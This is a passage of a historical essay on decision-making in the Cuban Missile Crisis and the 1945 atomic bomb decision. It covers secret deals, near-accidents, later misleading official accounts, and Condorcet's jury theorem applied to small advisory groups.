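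Rusk, McNamara, Bundy and Dillon advised Kennedy on both the Bay of Pigs invasion and the missile crisis, so the character and intelligence of the president and these advisers cannot by themselves explain why 1962 went better. One difference was that in 1962 the advisers weighed competing plans instead of a single plan backed by an agency. McNamara questioned the Joint Chiefs' preferred attack from the first day, and on 19 October separate teams wrote up the air strike and the blockade. Advisers also did more than represent their own departments. Dillon, the treasury secretary, argued about air strikes, and McNamara, the secretary of defense, opposed what his own generals wanted.

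Kennedy designed little of this process. Rusk suggested the rival papers during a deadlock while the president was away. On the first evening, Kennedy said the missiles showed that the Bay of Pigs landing had been "really right", if only they had done it right. Taylor pointed out that the current war plan called for a quarter of a million Americans to take the island, whereas the landing had used 1,800 Cubans. Later Kennedy was more cautious, saying that nobody knew how well an invasion would go and that with thousands of Americans dead in Cuba "you're in much more of a mess".

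In the first week, the procedure was probably the main influence on the decision. It gave Kennedy, who leaned towards bombing, several days of argument against it and a developed alternative. On 27 October, however, most of the same advisers, after long discussion, advised him to reject the trade. Had he simply followed their advice, he would have relied entirely on the Trollope ploy. He tried the ploy, but he also had Rusk prepare a statement that the United Nations could use to propose a public trade if it failed. As far as Rusk knew, only three people were aware of the statement.

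The ExComm helped to talk President Kennedy out of an air strike, but he settled the crisis largely without it. Nitze and Taylor, for example, were never told that Robert Kennedy had gone to see the Soviet ambassador. Welch and Blight observe that if the president was by then making the key decisions with one or two confidants, it hardly mattered any more whether the ExComm was free of groupthink.

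## What lay outside the ExComm's knowledge and control

Even the few people Kennedy confided in did not know how big the Soviet force in Cuba was or what weapons it had, and officers on both sides could start a battle without asking Washington or Moscow. Better intelligence might have filled the gaps in their knowledge, but even a president who knew everything would have depended on pilots, missile crews and submarine captains he could not speak to, and on a rival government with the same difficulty.

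### The force in Cuba

American intelligence estimated that 17,000 to 22,000 Soviet troops were in Cuba. Coleman puts the real number at about 42,000. He adds that analysts had spotted only 33 of the 42 medium-range missiles and admitted they could not know whether any nuclear warheads had arrived.

The Soviet Union had sent 158 nuclear warheads to Cuba, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Cuban Missile Crisis*. Sixty were for ballistic missiles that could reach the United States, though 24 of those never left their ship because the missiles they were meant for never reached Cuba. The other 98 were tactical warheads, meant for short-range use in battle. The National Security Archive (2013) lists 80 for cruise missiles with a range of 111 miles, 12 for Luna rockets and six bombs for aircraft.

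The first warheads landed on 4 October, ten days before the U-2 photographed the missile sites. Others came on the *Aleksandrovsk*, which reached a Cuban port at about the time the quarantine began. It carried 44 of the cruise missile warheads, each with a yield of 14,000 tons of TNT, nearly that of the Hiroshima bomb. Soviet troops were unloading its tactical warheads on the nights of 26, 27 and 28 October, as Kennedy's advisers argued about the American missiles in Turkey.

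American planners assumed that the ballistic missiles had nuclear warheads, but not that the short-range weapons did, even after they saw a Luna launcher in photographs on 25 October. They mistook the cruise missiles for a coastal-defence type with ordinary explosives. McNamara learned of the tactical nuclear warheads in January 1992, when General Anatoly Gribkov, one of the operation's planners, mentioned them at a conference in Havana.

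The military estimated that an invasion would cause 18,500 American casualties in the first ten days if neither side used nuclear weapons, according to the National Security Archive's *The Pentagon during the Cuban Missile Crisis*. On 2 November Taylor told Kennedy that he had no experience from which to estimate casualties if the defenders did use them. He expected heavy losses at the outset and promised an immediate and overwhelming nuclear reply. Soviet crews had the weapons, though Taylor seems to have pictured "foolhardy" Cubans firing them. Some of the cruise missiles were 15 miles from the American base at Guantanamo.

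Crews needed an order from Moscow to fire the ballistic missiles and, as far as anyone knows, codes as well. The tactical weapons had no such barrier. On 8 September the Defence Ministry drafted an order that would have let commanders in Cuba use them against an American attack if they could not reach Moscow. The defence minister, Marshal Rodion Malinovsky, never signed it, but Gribkov and other veterans said that he had given the commanders the same permission orally before they left.

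Whatever Malinovsky had told them, his superiors soon thought again. On the evening of 22 October the Presidium, the Communist Party's ruling committee, met to wait for Kennedy's speech. In the notes, published in the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Communist Party of the Soviet Union Presidium Protocol 60*, Khrushchev appears to consider answering an airborne assault with tactical nuclear weapons while holding back the ballistic missiles. Malinovsky advised waiting, so as not to give the Americans grounds for using nuclear weapons themselves. He then ordered General Issa Pliyev, who commanded the Soviet forces in Cuba, to prepare to repel an invasion without any of the warheads. At 4.30 p.m. Moscow time on 27 October, Malinovsky, in *Telegram from TROSTNIK (Soviet Defense Minister Rodion Malinovsky) to PAVLOV*, told Pliyev that "we categorically confirm" he could not use nuclear weapons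 without orders from Moscow. (Trostnik and Pavlov were code names.)

The National Security Archive's editors think Moscow would hardly have sent this telegram unless it feared that officers believed they had permission, and they conclude that the officers would almost certainly have used the weapons in their first salvo. The historians Sergey Radchenko and Vladislav Zubok, quoted in Haas's *Revisiting the Cuban Missile Crisis* (2023), doubt that the officers ever had the authority. The word "confirm" supports Radchenko and Zubok, since Pliyev already had the order of 22 October. But a telegram could not have physically stopped an officer who had working weapons and no radio contact while Americans were landing. General Nikolai Beloborodov, who was in charge of the warheads, later wrote that "only madmen could unleash a nuclear war", according to the National Security Archive's *Cuban Missile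 Crisis @ 60* (2022), but he wrote that in the 1990s, when the crisis was long past. The evidence doesn't fully support the editors' near-certainty, but the invasion planners had largely left out a risk that was far too large to omit.

The Soviet leaders had also weakened their own deterrent. They sent the tactical weapons to protect Cuba but kept them secret, so the weapons could not discourage a landing. Khrushchev partly recognized this on 22 October, when he regretted that Moscow had not published its treaty with Cuba.

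### Three incidents on one Saturday

Major Anderson's U-2 entered Cuban airspace at 10 a.m. Washington time on 27 October. *Note, R. Malinovsky to Comrade N.S. Khruschev*, which the Wilson Center published in 2023, says the aircraft flew over the island for an hour and 21 minutes, passing Guantanamo, before two missiles from the 507th Anti-Aircraft Missile Regiment shot it down. Malinovsky wrote that this was done to keep the photographs from the Americans. Unredacted adds that the troops feared the pilot had found the nuclear cruise missiles near Guantanamo.

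Pliyev's command had fired less than two hours after Malinovsky sent the ban on nuclear weapons. That telegram covered every kind of nuclear weapon on the island but did not mention ordinary anti-aircraft fire, the more likely way for a battle to begin that day. On 28 October Malinovsky told Pliyev that he had been "too hasty", because an agreement was emerging. By that evening Pliyev had orders not to fire the anti-aircraft missiles or send up fighters. Moscow tightened its control after the event, much as Truman did after an American crew bombed Nagasaki under a standing order.

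President Kennedy put off retaliating for the shooting. In a cable to the Soviet Foreign Ministry, the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, reported Robert Kennedy's warning that the U.S. military wanted to arm the reconnaissance planes and return fire, and that the government would have to agree.

Captain Charles Maultsby took off in the second U-2 from Eielson Air Force Base in Alaska for the North Pole, lost his way and flew over Siberia. Soviet fighters chased him but could not reach his altitude. According to the National Security Archive (2008), navigators guided him home by telling him to turn left until he saw Orion's Belt off his right wingtip. He shut down his engine at 1.28 p.m. Washington time, according to HistoryNet. He glided for nearly an hour and landed on an airstrip at Kotzebue, on Alaska's west coast.

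Two American F-102 fighters went up to meet him and keep the Soviet fighters out of Alaska. Because of the alert, they carried nuclear missiles built to destroy a fleet of bombers, and according to the Council on Foreign Relations they had no other weapons. A pilot who met a Soviet fighter would therefore have had to hold his fire or set off a nuclear explosion. General LeMay had proposed a worldwide alert on 22 October, and Taylor had written "OK" beside it. The alert was a routine precaution, and nobody in the Cabinet Room was thinking about the pilots it had armed with nuclear weapons.

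Kennedy heard about Maultsby after the plane had left Soviet airspace, and said there was always "some son-of-a-bitch who doesn't get the word". The remark was a little unfair, because no one had sent any word. Neither the White House nor the Pentagon had considered that a U-2 might go missing over the Soviet Union. Khrushchev complained about the flight in his letter the next day.

The third incident happened at sea, and the ExComm never heard of it. Four Soviet diesel submarines had left the Kola Bay, in the far north of Russia, on 1 October, each with one nuclear torpedo. Kennedy and his advisers had discussed the Navy's practice of dropping small depth charges to signal submarines to surface, but they did not know the submarines carried nuclear torpedoes. The Joint Chiefs met for six and a half hours on 27 October without learning that American ships were dropping explosives on one of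 the submarines (Blanton 2022, *Crise dos mísseis soviéticos em Cuba*).

The submarine was B-59, under Captain Valentin Savitsky. Its batteries were exhausted, and that night it surfaced among American destroyers. Vasili Arkhipov, chief of staff of the submarine brigade, was aboard and described the scene at a conference in Moscow in 1997. He said planes flew 20 to 30 metres above the conning tower with searchlights on and fired more than 300 shells past the boat. A captain in that position might have dived by instinct, he said, and once the boat was under water nobody would have asked whether the plane had been shooting at it or around it. Arkhipov did not mention his own part, and he used the word "nuclear" only when referring to a newspaper headline.

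Other submariners, in accounts collected by the National Security Archive (2022), said that Savitsky did order a dive and call for the nuclear torpedo. In a 2012 account by Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another of the four submarines, Savitsky could not get below because a signals officer and his equipment were blocking the narrow stairway. Arkhipov, who was still on the tower, saw that the Americans were only signalling, called Savitsky back and calmed him. The order never reached the officer in charge of the torpedo.

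Savitsky very likely panicked and Arkhipov very likely steadied him. How close Savitsky came to firing is much less clear, because several people would still have had to act on an order that had not left the tower. Some accounts are more definite than the evidence supports. In 2002 Thomas Blanton, the National Security Archive's director, told a newspaper that "a guy called Vasili Arkhipov saved the world", and Michigan Public (2022) repeats the line in an account where Arkhipov refuses to let the captain fire. But none of the men who described the order had been on the tower to hear the exchange, Ketov was not even on the submarine, and the one eyewitness who spoke offered a hypothetical. On the other hand, Arkhipov had reasons to say little. He thought the press was out to defame the navy, and the commanders' draft report of December 1962, which he probably wrote himself, does not mention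 the incident.

### The other small circle

Notes of the Presidium meeting of 22 and 23 October list thirteen members and officials, as many people as the ExComm had. But Kennedy's advisers had argued for a week over what he should do, while the Presidium mostly approved what Khrushchev proposed.

The Soviet Defence Ministry put its plan for Cuba to the Presidium on 24 May 1962, and the leadership gave final approval on 10 June. The plan depended on keeping the missiles secret until they were in place, but documents that the Russian Defence Ministry declassified in May 2022 show how little the planners knew about the island. Radchenko and Zubok, in *Blundering on the brink*, describe how Marshal Sergei Biryuzov, the head of the missile forces, went to Cuba disguised as an agricultural expert and reported that palm trees would hide the missiles. In July General Igor Statsenko, who was to command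 the missile division, flew over the sites and saw that the trees stood 40 to 50 feet apart. He and his colleagues told their superiors at once, but the news apparently never reached Khrushchev.

Troops also complained about corroded equipment, failing fuses and generator blackouts in the tropical heat. According to the Wilson Center's *Blundering on the Brink*, officers asked for help in the spring and summer, and Moscow did nothing until August. Khrushchev did not know what his own generals knew. That problem was easier to fix than the ExComm's ignorance of what an enemy was hiding from it, and arguably less excusable.

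Khrushchev could attend to detail. On 6 September, two days after the White House warned against offensive weapons in Cuba, Malinovsky offered him more tactical weapons. The next day Khrushchev accepted the Luna rockets and the aircraft bombs but turned down 18 nuclear-armed Scud missiles. He settled the size of this arsenal alone, in about a day, and the ExComm's members did not hear about it for thirty years.

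Once Kennedy had found the missiles, Khrushchev's first concern was to avoid a war. "We wanted to intimidate and restrain the USA", he told the Presidium on 22 October, and he called it tragic that the Americans could attack, the Soviets would respond, and the fighting could escalate into a large-scale war. The Presidium turned back most of the ships still on their way but let the four submarines go on, apparently without discussing what their captains might do with the torpedoes.

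The Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Protocol 61* records that on 25 October Khrushchev was already proposing to dismantle the missiles in return for an American promise not to touch Cuba. Six colleagues called this correct and reasonable. Two days later he told them that the Americans probably would not invade, though nobody could guarantee it, and he asked for more. If the United States also gave up its bases in Turkey and Pakistan, he said, "we will end up victorious". The archive's *Protocol 62* records that everyone supported him. He dropped the demand about Pakistan before sending his letter to Kennedy.

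On 28 October Khrushchev gave way. According to the Wilson Center Digital Archive's very short *Protocol 63*, he announced that the forces had an order to retaliate if the Americans attacked, and that "we agree to dismantle the missile installations". Then he dictated the letters. The notes of these meetings contain no real disagreement, but they are only a few pages of jottings, and an objection could easily have gone unrecorded, so they are much weaker evidence of how people argued than Kennedy's tapes are.

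Fidel Castro belonged to neither circle, although his country was the most likely battlefield. On 26 October he wrote to Khrushchev that if the Americans invaded, "that would be the moment to eliminate this danger forever". Unredacted interprets this as a call for nuclear war that helped persuade Khrushchev to remove the weapons. Khrushchev had proposed dismantling the missiles the day before Castro wrote, so the letter cannot have given him the idea. But it may well have hurried him, since he demanded more on the 27th but accepted terms on the 28th.

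Even then, Khrushchev had agreed to remove only the weapons that Kennedy called offensive. Moscow meant to leave the tactical warheads in Cuba. On 8 November Anastas Mikoyan, the deputy premier Khrushchev had sent to Havana, proposed training Cubans to take over all the remaining weapons, and Moscow agreed. Mikoyan changed his mind after two more weeks with Castro, who ordered his gunners to fire on low-flying American aircraft and told his representative at the United Nations that Cuba had tactical nuclear weapons and should keep them. On 22 November Mikoyan told Castro that an unpublished Soviet law, which he had most likely made up, forbade the transfer. All 98 tactical warheads were still on the island when Kennedy lifted the quarantine on 20 November. The last of them left on 1 December without any American noticing.

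### Luck, caution and the odds of war

Radchenko and Zubok write that the difference between catastrophe and peace often comes down to "pure chance". In the same article, they credit the settlement to the caution of both leaders. These claims can both be true if caution kept the leaders from choosing war, while chance determined whether a war started without their decision.

There is strong evidence that both leaders were cautious in the decisions they made themselves. By 25 October Khrushchev was looking for a way out, and by the 27th Kennedy was ready to trade missiles to get one. According to Stern in History News Network, Kennedy had turned down steps that included attacking a Soviet submarine to enforce the quarantine and seizing a Soviet ship that had already turned round. If a deliberate attack had been the only danger, war would have been fairly unlikely by that weekend, though neither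 man could be sure of this because he had to guess at the other's intentions.

The leaders' caution did much less to prevent accidents. Neither Kennedy nor Khrushchev controlled whether a Soviet fighter caught Maultsby, or who was standing on B-59's stairway. An accident would still have led to war only through a leader's response, and the loss of Anderson's plane tested how the leaders would respond. Soviet missiles had killed an American officer and Kennedy's advisers wanted to retaliate, but neither government escalated. This is the best evidence that the two leaders could hold back after a shock. It is weaker evidence that they would have done so after a nuclear torpedo attack, because Kennedy could delay responding to one pilot's death, but the loss of a destroyer and its whole crew would have been far harder to overlook.

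Blanton argues that the run of incidents on 27 October frightened Kennedy and Khrushchev into the deal. The Presidium notes fit this only in part, because Khrushchev had offered the basic bargain two days earlier. But they do fit the idea that the incidents stopped him from haggling. In that case, the crisis might have lasted longer if that day had been slightly quieter.

Theodore Sorensen recalled Kennedy saying afterwards that the odds of war had been "between one out of three and even", a figure that the Belfer Center's *Plokhy’s New Cuban Missile Crisis Book* repeats. It is good evidence of how frightened Kennedy had been, but it was not a measurement and cannot be checked. He would have put the odds higher had he known about the tactical warheads or the torpedo on B-59, and lower had he known that Khrushchev had told his colleagues on 25 October that he was willing to take the missiles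 home. Even odds look too high for a war that either leader would have chosen, and there is no sound basis for estimating the odds of an accidental one.

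## How secrecy shaped the 1962 settlement and later accounts of both decisions

By the evening of 27 October 1962 Kennedy had given up trying to persuade the whole ExComm to accept a missile trade. When the late-afternoon meeting ended, he invited eight people into the Oval Office: his brother Robert, Rusk, McNamara, Bundy, Ball, Gilpatric, Thompson and Sorensen. Stern reconstructs what followed in History News Network's *The Cuban Missile Crisis Myth You Probably Believe*. The president said that Robert was about to see Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador, and asked what Robert should tell him. They soon agreed that Robert should warn that an attack was imminent and promise that the United States would not invade Cuba. The president also wanted to offer something on Turkey. Rusk suggested that Robert should rule out a public exchange but say that the president was prepared to remove the Jupiter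 missiles there once the crisis was over. If the Soviets ever referred to that offer, it would be void.

By the National Security Archive's count, those eight and the president were the only nine American officials who knew of the deal at the time. Kennedy had not invited the other four regular members of the ExComm: Vice President Johnson, who would succeed him a year later; Treasury Secretary Dillon; McCone, the head of the CIA; and General Taylor, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs. They went on advising him without knowing what he had offered.

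Robert Kennedy's *Memorandum for Dean Rusk on Meeting with Anatoly F. Dobrynin* (1962) says that he phoned the ambassador at about 7.15 p.m. and asked him to come to the Justice Department half an hour later. Dobrynin's *Cable, Ambassador Dobrynin to the Soviet Foreign Ministry, Meeting with Robert Kennedy* (1962) reports that they talked alone. Peter Kornbluh's *How JFK Sacrificed Adlai Stevenson* (2022) quotes its passage on Turkey, in which Robert Kennedy said that removing the missiles would take four to five months, that the president could say nothing about it in public, and that only two or three people in Washington knew besides the two brothers. The real number was seven, and he was presumably trying to impress on Dobrynin how secret the promise was.

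The Jupiter missiles that Kennedy agreed to remove from Turkey had little military value. Barton Bernstein (1980), in *The Cuban Missile Crisis*, describes the fifteen missiles as inaccurate, slow to fire and so thin-skinned that a sniper's bullet could disable one. They were unlikely to survive a Soviet attack, so they were useful only for striking first. Kennedy's own administration had installed them, under an agreement Eisenhower had made with Turkey in 1959, although some memoirists claimed that Kennedy had ordered their removal before the crisis and was shocked to find them still there. A congressional committee had urged him to send a missile submarine instead, but after his unhappy summit with Khrushchev in Vienna in June 1961, officials feared that cancelling the Jupiters would look weak. In 1962 Kennedy had much the same reason for not removing them openly.

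### What the secret bought and what it cost

The National Security Archive explains that an open trade would have looked to the American public and NATO like a concession to blackmail. Turkey's government had already refused such a trade, and most of the ExComm opposed it. By making the promise privately, Kennedy could offer a concession he thought reasonable without first persuading either of them.

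Robert Kennedy also had a more personal reason for secrecy. On 28 October Khrushchev wrote the president a private letter to get the arrangement on paper. Dobrynin delivered it on the 29th, and Robert Kennedy handed it back the next day. According to the National Security Archive's *The Cuban Missile Crisis Cover-Up* (2022), he said that such a letter might surface one day and do "irreparable harm" to his political career. But he confirmed the understanding orally. Dobrynin told Moscow in *Telegram from Soviet Ambassador to the USA A F Dobrynin* (1962) that the Americans would carry it out on the schedule already given, without any mention of a connection with Cuba.

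This arrangement put Khrushchev at a disadvantage. As Bernstein summarises the critics, he had to trust a hedged private promise and accept defeat in public, or face an invasion. Bernstein could not tell from the documents open in 1980 whether Kennedy would have given a public pledge if Khrushchev had insisted on one. Rusk later revealed the plan to have the United Nations propose a public trade, which makes it more likely that Kennedy would have given way. But that evidence depends heavily on Rusk's memory, and Kennedy never had to use the plan.

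Khrushchev kept the deal on the Turkish missiles secret from his allies. On 30 October he told the Czechoslovak leader, Antonín Novotný, that he had dropped the demand about Turkey and settled for the American promise not to invade Cuba, according to the National Security Archive's *The Cuban Missile Crisis @ 60* (2022). Castro found out in Moscow the following spring, when Khrushchev was reading him a document and carelessly included the passage on the Turkish missiles. Castro asked him to read it again, but Khrushchev laughed and moved on.

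The Americans then had to remove the missiles without seeming to keep a bargain. They took the Jupiters out of Italy as well, to make the Turkish withdrawal less conspicuous, and told the Italian and Turkish governments that they were replacing obsolete missiles with submarines. McNamara put John McNaughton, the Defense Department's general counsel, in charge and told him not to ask why, because "I'm not going to tell you." McNaughton later assured an interviewer that the operation had nothing to do with the missile crisis, and he may well have believed it. Robert Kennedy had promised that the removal would take four or five months. According to the National Security Archive, the last Jupiter in Turkey came down on 24 April 1963, nearly six months after his promise.

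Many people guessed that there had been a deal. Henry Kissinger, then a Harvard professor, visited Rome in January 1963 and reported that almost everyone he met believed there had been one. Senator John Stennis was also convinced of it. McNamara and Rusk told Congress that there had been no deal, and the president and McNamara told the Italian prime minister the same.

### The administration's version

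Kennedy began misleading people within hours of Khrushchev's announcement. On 28 October he telephoned the three living former presidents. He told Eisenhower that "we couldn't get into that deal" on Turkey, and told Truman and Hoover that Khrushchev had gone back to his earlier offer. Eisenhower, who had dealt with Khrushchev, asked whether the Soviets had attached any other conditions. Kennedy said the only one was that the United States would not invade Cuba.

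In early December the *Saturday Evening Post* ran "In Time of Crisis", by the journalists Stewart Alsop and Charles Bartlett, both friends of the president. They opened with a remark they attributed to Rusk, "We're eyeball to eyeball, and I think the other fellow just blinked." They also quoted an "unadmiring official" who said that Adlai Stevenson, the ambassador to the United Nations, had "wanted a Munich". On 17 October Stevenson had written to Kennedy, advising him to make clear, before starting anything, that nuclear missile bases anywhere were negotiable. The article made a missile trade look like a weak man's idea that the president had rejected.

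Kennedy falsely told Stevenson in a letter that he had not talked to any newspapermen about the crisis. Bartlett said in an oral history that he had shown Kennedy the section on Stevenson before publication and that Kennedy had not objected. The historian Gregg Herken says that Kennedy also pencilled the Munich line into the draft himself. Nobody can check the handwriting, because Alsop sent the page back to the president and understood that it had been burnt. Herken relies on the recollection of Alsop's son and on 1964 letters between Alsop and his editor, in which the editor describes the pencilled quotation and Alsop insists that Kennedy's part stay secret. Kennedy probably did write the line, since both men had worked on the article and had little reason to invent this in private.

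Kornbluh argues that Kennedy had secretly taken Stevenson's advice. Kennedy did take it on the Jupiter missiles, though McNamara had also raised giving them up. But Stevenson also wanted to offer the base at Guantanamo and to include negotiation in the president's first speech, and Kennedy did neither.

### *Thirteen Days* and the second letter

Robert Kennedy's memoir of the crisis, *Thirteen Days*, came out in 1969, the year after his assassination. In it he took credit for the Trollope ploy of answering Khrushchev's first letter and ignoring the second. Alsop and Bartlett, drawing on leaks from the Kennedys, had already credited him in 1962. A television film based on the memoir, *The Missiles of October*, brought the story to a much larger audience in 1974.

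Stern calls the ploy a myth that insiders invented to hide the trade. That goes slightly too far, since the advisers did urge the president to answer the first letter, and he did. But the claim that he relied on the ploy is untrue. On the tapes, he agrees to try it with little hope that it will work. His letter also did not quite ignore the second offer, because it left room to discuss wider issues once the crisis in Cuba was over. Anyone who believed the memoir would conclude that a clever reply had spared the United States from giving anything up.

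Sorensen, who prepared the manuscript for publication, had helped to create that impression. At a conference in Moscow in 1989, he confessed that Robert Kennedy's diary was "very explicit" about the deal and that he had cut the admission because the deal was still secret. Traces of it remained in the published book, where Robert Kennedy denies any quid pro quo but tells Dobrynin that the missiles will be gone soon after the crisis. The political scientist Graham Allison concluded from this in 1971 that "it could not have been plainer" that there had been a bargain. Kornbluh counts Allison's book among those built on the false story, which gives Allison too little credit.

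### Stimson's article of 1947

McGeorge Bundy, who helped keep the secret of 1962, had also worked on the most influential early account of the decision to use the atomic bomb. *Harper's Magazine* published Stimson's "The Decision to Use the Atomic Bomb" in February 1947. James Conant, who had sat on the Interim Committee, had pressed for the article because he was worried about the growing criticism of the bombings. Bundy, then in his twenties and helping Stimson with his memoirs, did much of the drafting.

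Stimson wrote that the Interim Committee had carefully considered a detailed warning and a demonstration and rejected both as impractical. He also wrote that he had been told an invasion might cause more than a million casualties among American forces alone. He called the destruction of the two cities "our least abhorrent choice". A reader would naturally picture officials who had laid out the alternatives and picked the least bad one.

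Much of this was accurate but incomplete. Stimson printed some of his own memoranda, and he also wrote that he had never heard any responsible member of the government suggest not using the bomb in the war. That admission is hard to reconcile with a deliberate choice, but the article's title makes it easy to overlook. Stimson did not explain that the committee had first discussed a demonstration over lunch, or that he had looked forward to the bomb's leverage over Moscow. He printed his advice that Japan might keep its dynasty but did not describe his failure to get that promise restored to the Potsdam Declaration. Historians still argue about where he got the figure of a million casualties. Marshall's much lower figure of 18 June does not settle the question because it covered only the first month on Kyushu.

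Stimson's omissions differed in kind from Kennedy's. Stimson was defending a policy that everyone knew about, and he made the thinking behind it look more thorough than it was. Kennedy and his advisers denied a deal they had made over the Jupiter missiles. A careful reader could have found some of the weaknesses in Stimson's case from his own text, but readers of the *Saturday Evening Post* account of the crisis had no way to learn about the deal.

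Bundy eventually corrected both accounts in *Danger and Survival* (1988). He acknowledged the promise about the Jupiters and wrote that he and his colleagues had "denied in every forum that there was any deal." He also described his work as Stimson's scribe, and said he now very much doubted that the search for alternatives in 1945 had been as long or as deep as the subject deserved.

### Who held the records

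| Account | What its authors left out | Who corrected it | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stimson's article, 1947 | How briefly officials had discussed alternatives; the hope of leverage over Moscow | Gar Alperovitz, using Stimson's diary, 1965; Bundy, 1988 | 18 to 41 years |
| "In Time of Crisis", 1962 | The promise about the Jupiters | Bundy, 1988; Dobrynin and Sorensen, 1989 | 26 to 27 years |
| "In Time of Crisis", 1962 | Kennedy's part in the attack on Stevenson | Herken, 2014 | About 52 years |
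| *Thirteen Days*, 1969 | The explicit bargain in Robert Kennedy's diary | Sorensen, 1989 | 20 years |

When a few people decide something in secret, they are usually the only witnesses and often control the papers, so they tend to write the first history as well. Sorensen, Robert Kennedy and the White House aide Arthur Schlesinger wrote the early books on the 1962 crisis. Schwarz (2013), in *The Real Cuban Missile Crisis*, complains that the administration fed its version to a credulous press and then repeated it in memoirs. Friendly writers also had better access. With the family's permission, Schlesinger used Robert Kennedy's papers for a 1978 biography, but in 1979 the Kennedy Library told Bernstein that the sections on the crisis were still closed to independent scholars. Bernstein had to work from minutes and cables, and in 1980 he could establish only that the president had made a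 "hedged promise".

Historians got much of the rest by pressing for it. In April 1987 the National Security Archive, a private research group, asked the State Department for its files on the crisis, and nine months later it sued. By mid-1989 the department had released about 2,000 documents, according to Chang and Kornbluh. The Kennedy Library began to release transcripts of the ExComm tapes in 1987, and scholars have had the recordings themselves since 1997. The Cold War International History Project (2024) points out that conferences of participants in Havana in 1992 and 2002 brought Castro back into a history that early American accounts had told largely without him.

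Some of the record is still missing. Rusk's notes of his telephone calls during the crisis have not survived. Around 2001, officials removed many documents from the State Department's open files and reclassified them. Unredacted (2012) compares two releases of Gilpatric's notes from 20 October 1962. Pentagon reviewers had blacked out the mention of Jupiter missiles in Turkey, although the Defense Department had published that fact in its own official histories.

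### Did the false story teach officials the wrong lesson?

The best evidence that secrecy shaped later accounts of the crisis comes from the Pentagon. About two weeks after Khrushchev gave way, the Defense Department's international security office wrote a long study of the lessons of Cuba. Its analysts did not know that Kennedy had secretly agreed to remove the Jupiter missiles from Turkey. They called the crisis "a controlled conflict" and concluded that the Soviets had backed down because the United States was ready to attack and the Soviets would have lost. The analysts worked honestly from what they had, but officials who knew about the agreement had withheld it, and it would have complicated the study's conclusion.

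In the spring of 1963, while the Air Force was taking down the Jupiter missiles, Bundy was drawing lessons from the crisis in public too. He spoke of its "extraordinary pedagogical importance" in a speech to the Harvard Club of Boston, according to Commentary's *The Missiles of October Twenty Years Later*.

Leslie Gelb (2012), in *The Myth That Screwed Up 50 Years of U.S. Foreign Policy*, rejects the story that Kennedy forced Khrushchev to retreat through military superiority and an iron will. Gelb, who directed policy planning at the Defense Department in the late 1960s, told WNYC Studios that the myth carried over into Vietnam as the belief that "you couldn't compromise with the North Vietnamese".

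But McNamara, Rusk and Bundy, who helped take the United States into Vietnam, had been in the Oval Office on 27 October. They knew that Kennedy had traded missiles, and they supported escalation anyway. Ball also knew, but he argued against it. The historian Eliot Cohen, whose explanation is summarised in a report for the United States Institute of Peace, blames the hubris that success in 1962 bred in the small circle around Kennedy and Johnson. That fits the three men who supported escalation better than deception does, because people can become overconfident about a victory even when they know what they conceded to win it.

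The lesson about firmness was also partly true. Khrushchev told Novotný that the threat of an invasion had forced him to act quickly. In a private letter on 26 October, the evening before he publicly asked for the Jupiters to be removed, he had offered to remove the missiles from Cuba in return for a promise not to invade. American military pressure clearly helped to bring about the settlement. The Pentagon's analysts were wrong to leave no room for concessions, since the promise not to invade was itself a public concession.

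The false story probably had more influence on people who knew only that version. In Gelb and Gwertzman's *Lessons From the Cuban Missile Crisis*, Gelb argues that the story made sensible choices harder for presidents. This could be true even of a president who knew what had really happened, because voters and Congress did not. During the crisis Johnson had suggested telling the Turks that submarines would protect them better than the Jupiters, but Kennedy's circle did not tell him that the president had made the trade. They also did not tell Taylor, who became Johnson's ambassador in Saigon in 1964. Both men had learned about 1962 from an account that their colleagues knew was false, though their ignorance does not explain the war in Vietnam, where they faced a different enemy with different aims.

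## Whether a larger group would have decided better

Truman and Kennedy both left most of their governments out of their decisions. One practical objection is that advisers all make mistakes, but not the same ones, so a large group should be able to outvote its members' errors. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, turned this idea into a theorem in 1785.

### When more people help

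Suppose a group has to choose between two answers, one of them correct, by majority vote. Condorcet assumed that each member is more likely to be right than wrong, and that one member's mistake does not make another's more likely. It follows that a larger group is more reliable than a smaller one, and that its chance of being right approaches certainty as it grows. If each of n people is right with probability p, and n is odd so that nobody has to break a tie, the chance that most of them are right is:

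P = Σ C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, added up for every k from (n + 1)/2 to n

Here k is the number of people who are right, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k people out of n. For 11 people who are each right 60% of the time, the sum runs from k = 6 to k = 11 and gives a majority about a 75% chance of being right. For 101 people, the chance is about 98%. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) compares this to tossing a coin that is biased towards the truth. The more often someone tosses it, the more likely most of the tosses are to be correct.

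People who have never met can still make the same mistake if they have read the same report. Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, imagine that the wind blows an innocent person's hair to the scene of a crime. Every juror may reason sensibly from this evidence and still reach the wrong verdict, and adding a thousand jurors would not help. They proved that when all the jurors see the same evidence, the majority's reliability can at best approach the probability that the evidence isn't misleading.

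Suppose the 11 people share one briefing that misleads them all one time in five. Each person is right 30% of the time when it misleads them and 67.5% of the time when it doesn't. On average, each is still right 60% of the time (0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.675), so nobody has become a worse judge.

| Size of group | Right if members err independently | Right when the shared briefing is sound | Right when it misleads | Right overall with the shared briefing |
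|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 67.5% | 30% | 60% |
| 11 | 75% | 89% | 8% | 73% |
| 101 | 98% | Almost 100% | Almost 0% | Just under 80% |
| No limit | Approaches 100% | Approaches 100% | Approaches 0% | Approaches 80% |

A group of any size can be right at most 80% of the time, because its members all share the same information. When the briefing misleads them, adding people makes a correct decision less likely. One person alone would be right three times in ten, but a majority of eleven would be right less than once in ten. Improving the briefing helps more than enlarging the group. If the eleven could halve the chance that it misleads them, to one in ten, they would be right about 81% of the time, which is better than a group of any size could do with the original briefing.

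Kennedy's advisers worked from the same photographs and intelligence estimates, and none of them knew about the tactical warheads in Cuba. Fifty more officials reading the same papers would not have known either. In 1945, adding Joseph Grew, the former ambassador in Tokyo, to the Interim Committee would probably have improved its judgement more than adding another eight people from the War Department.

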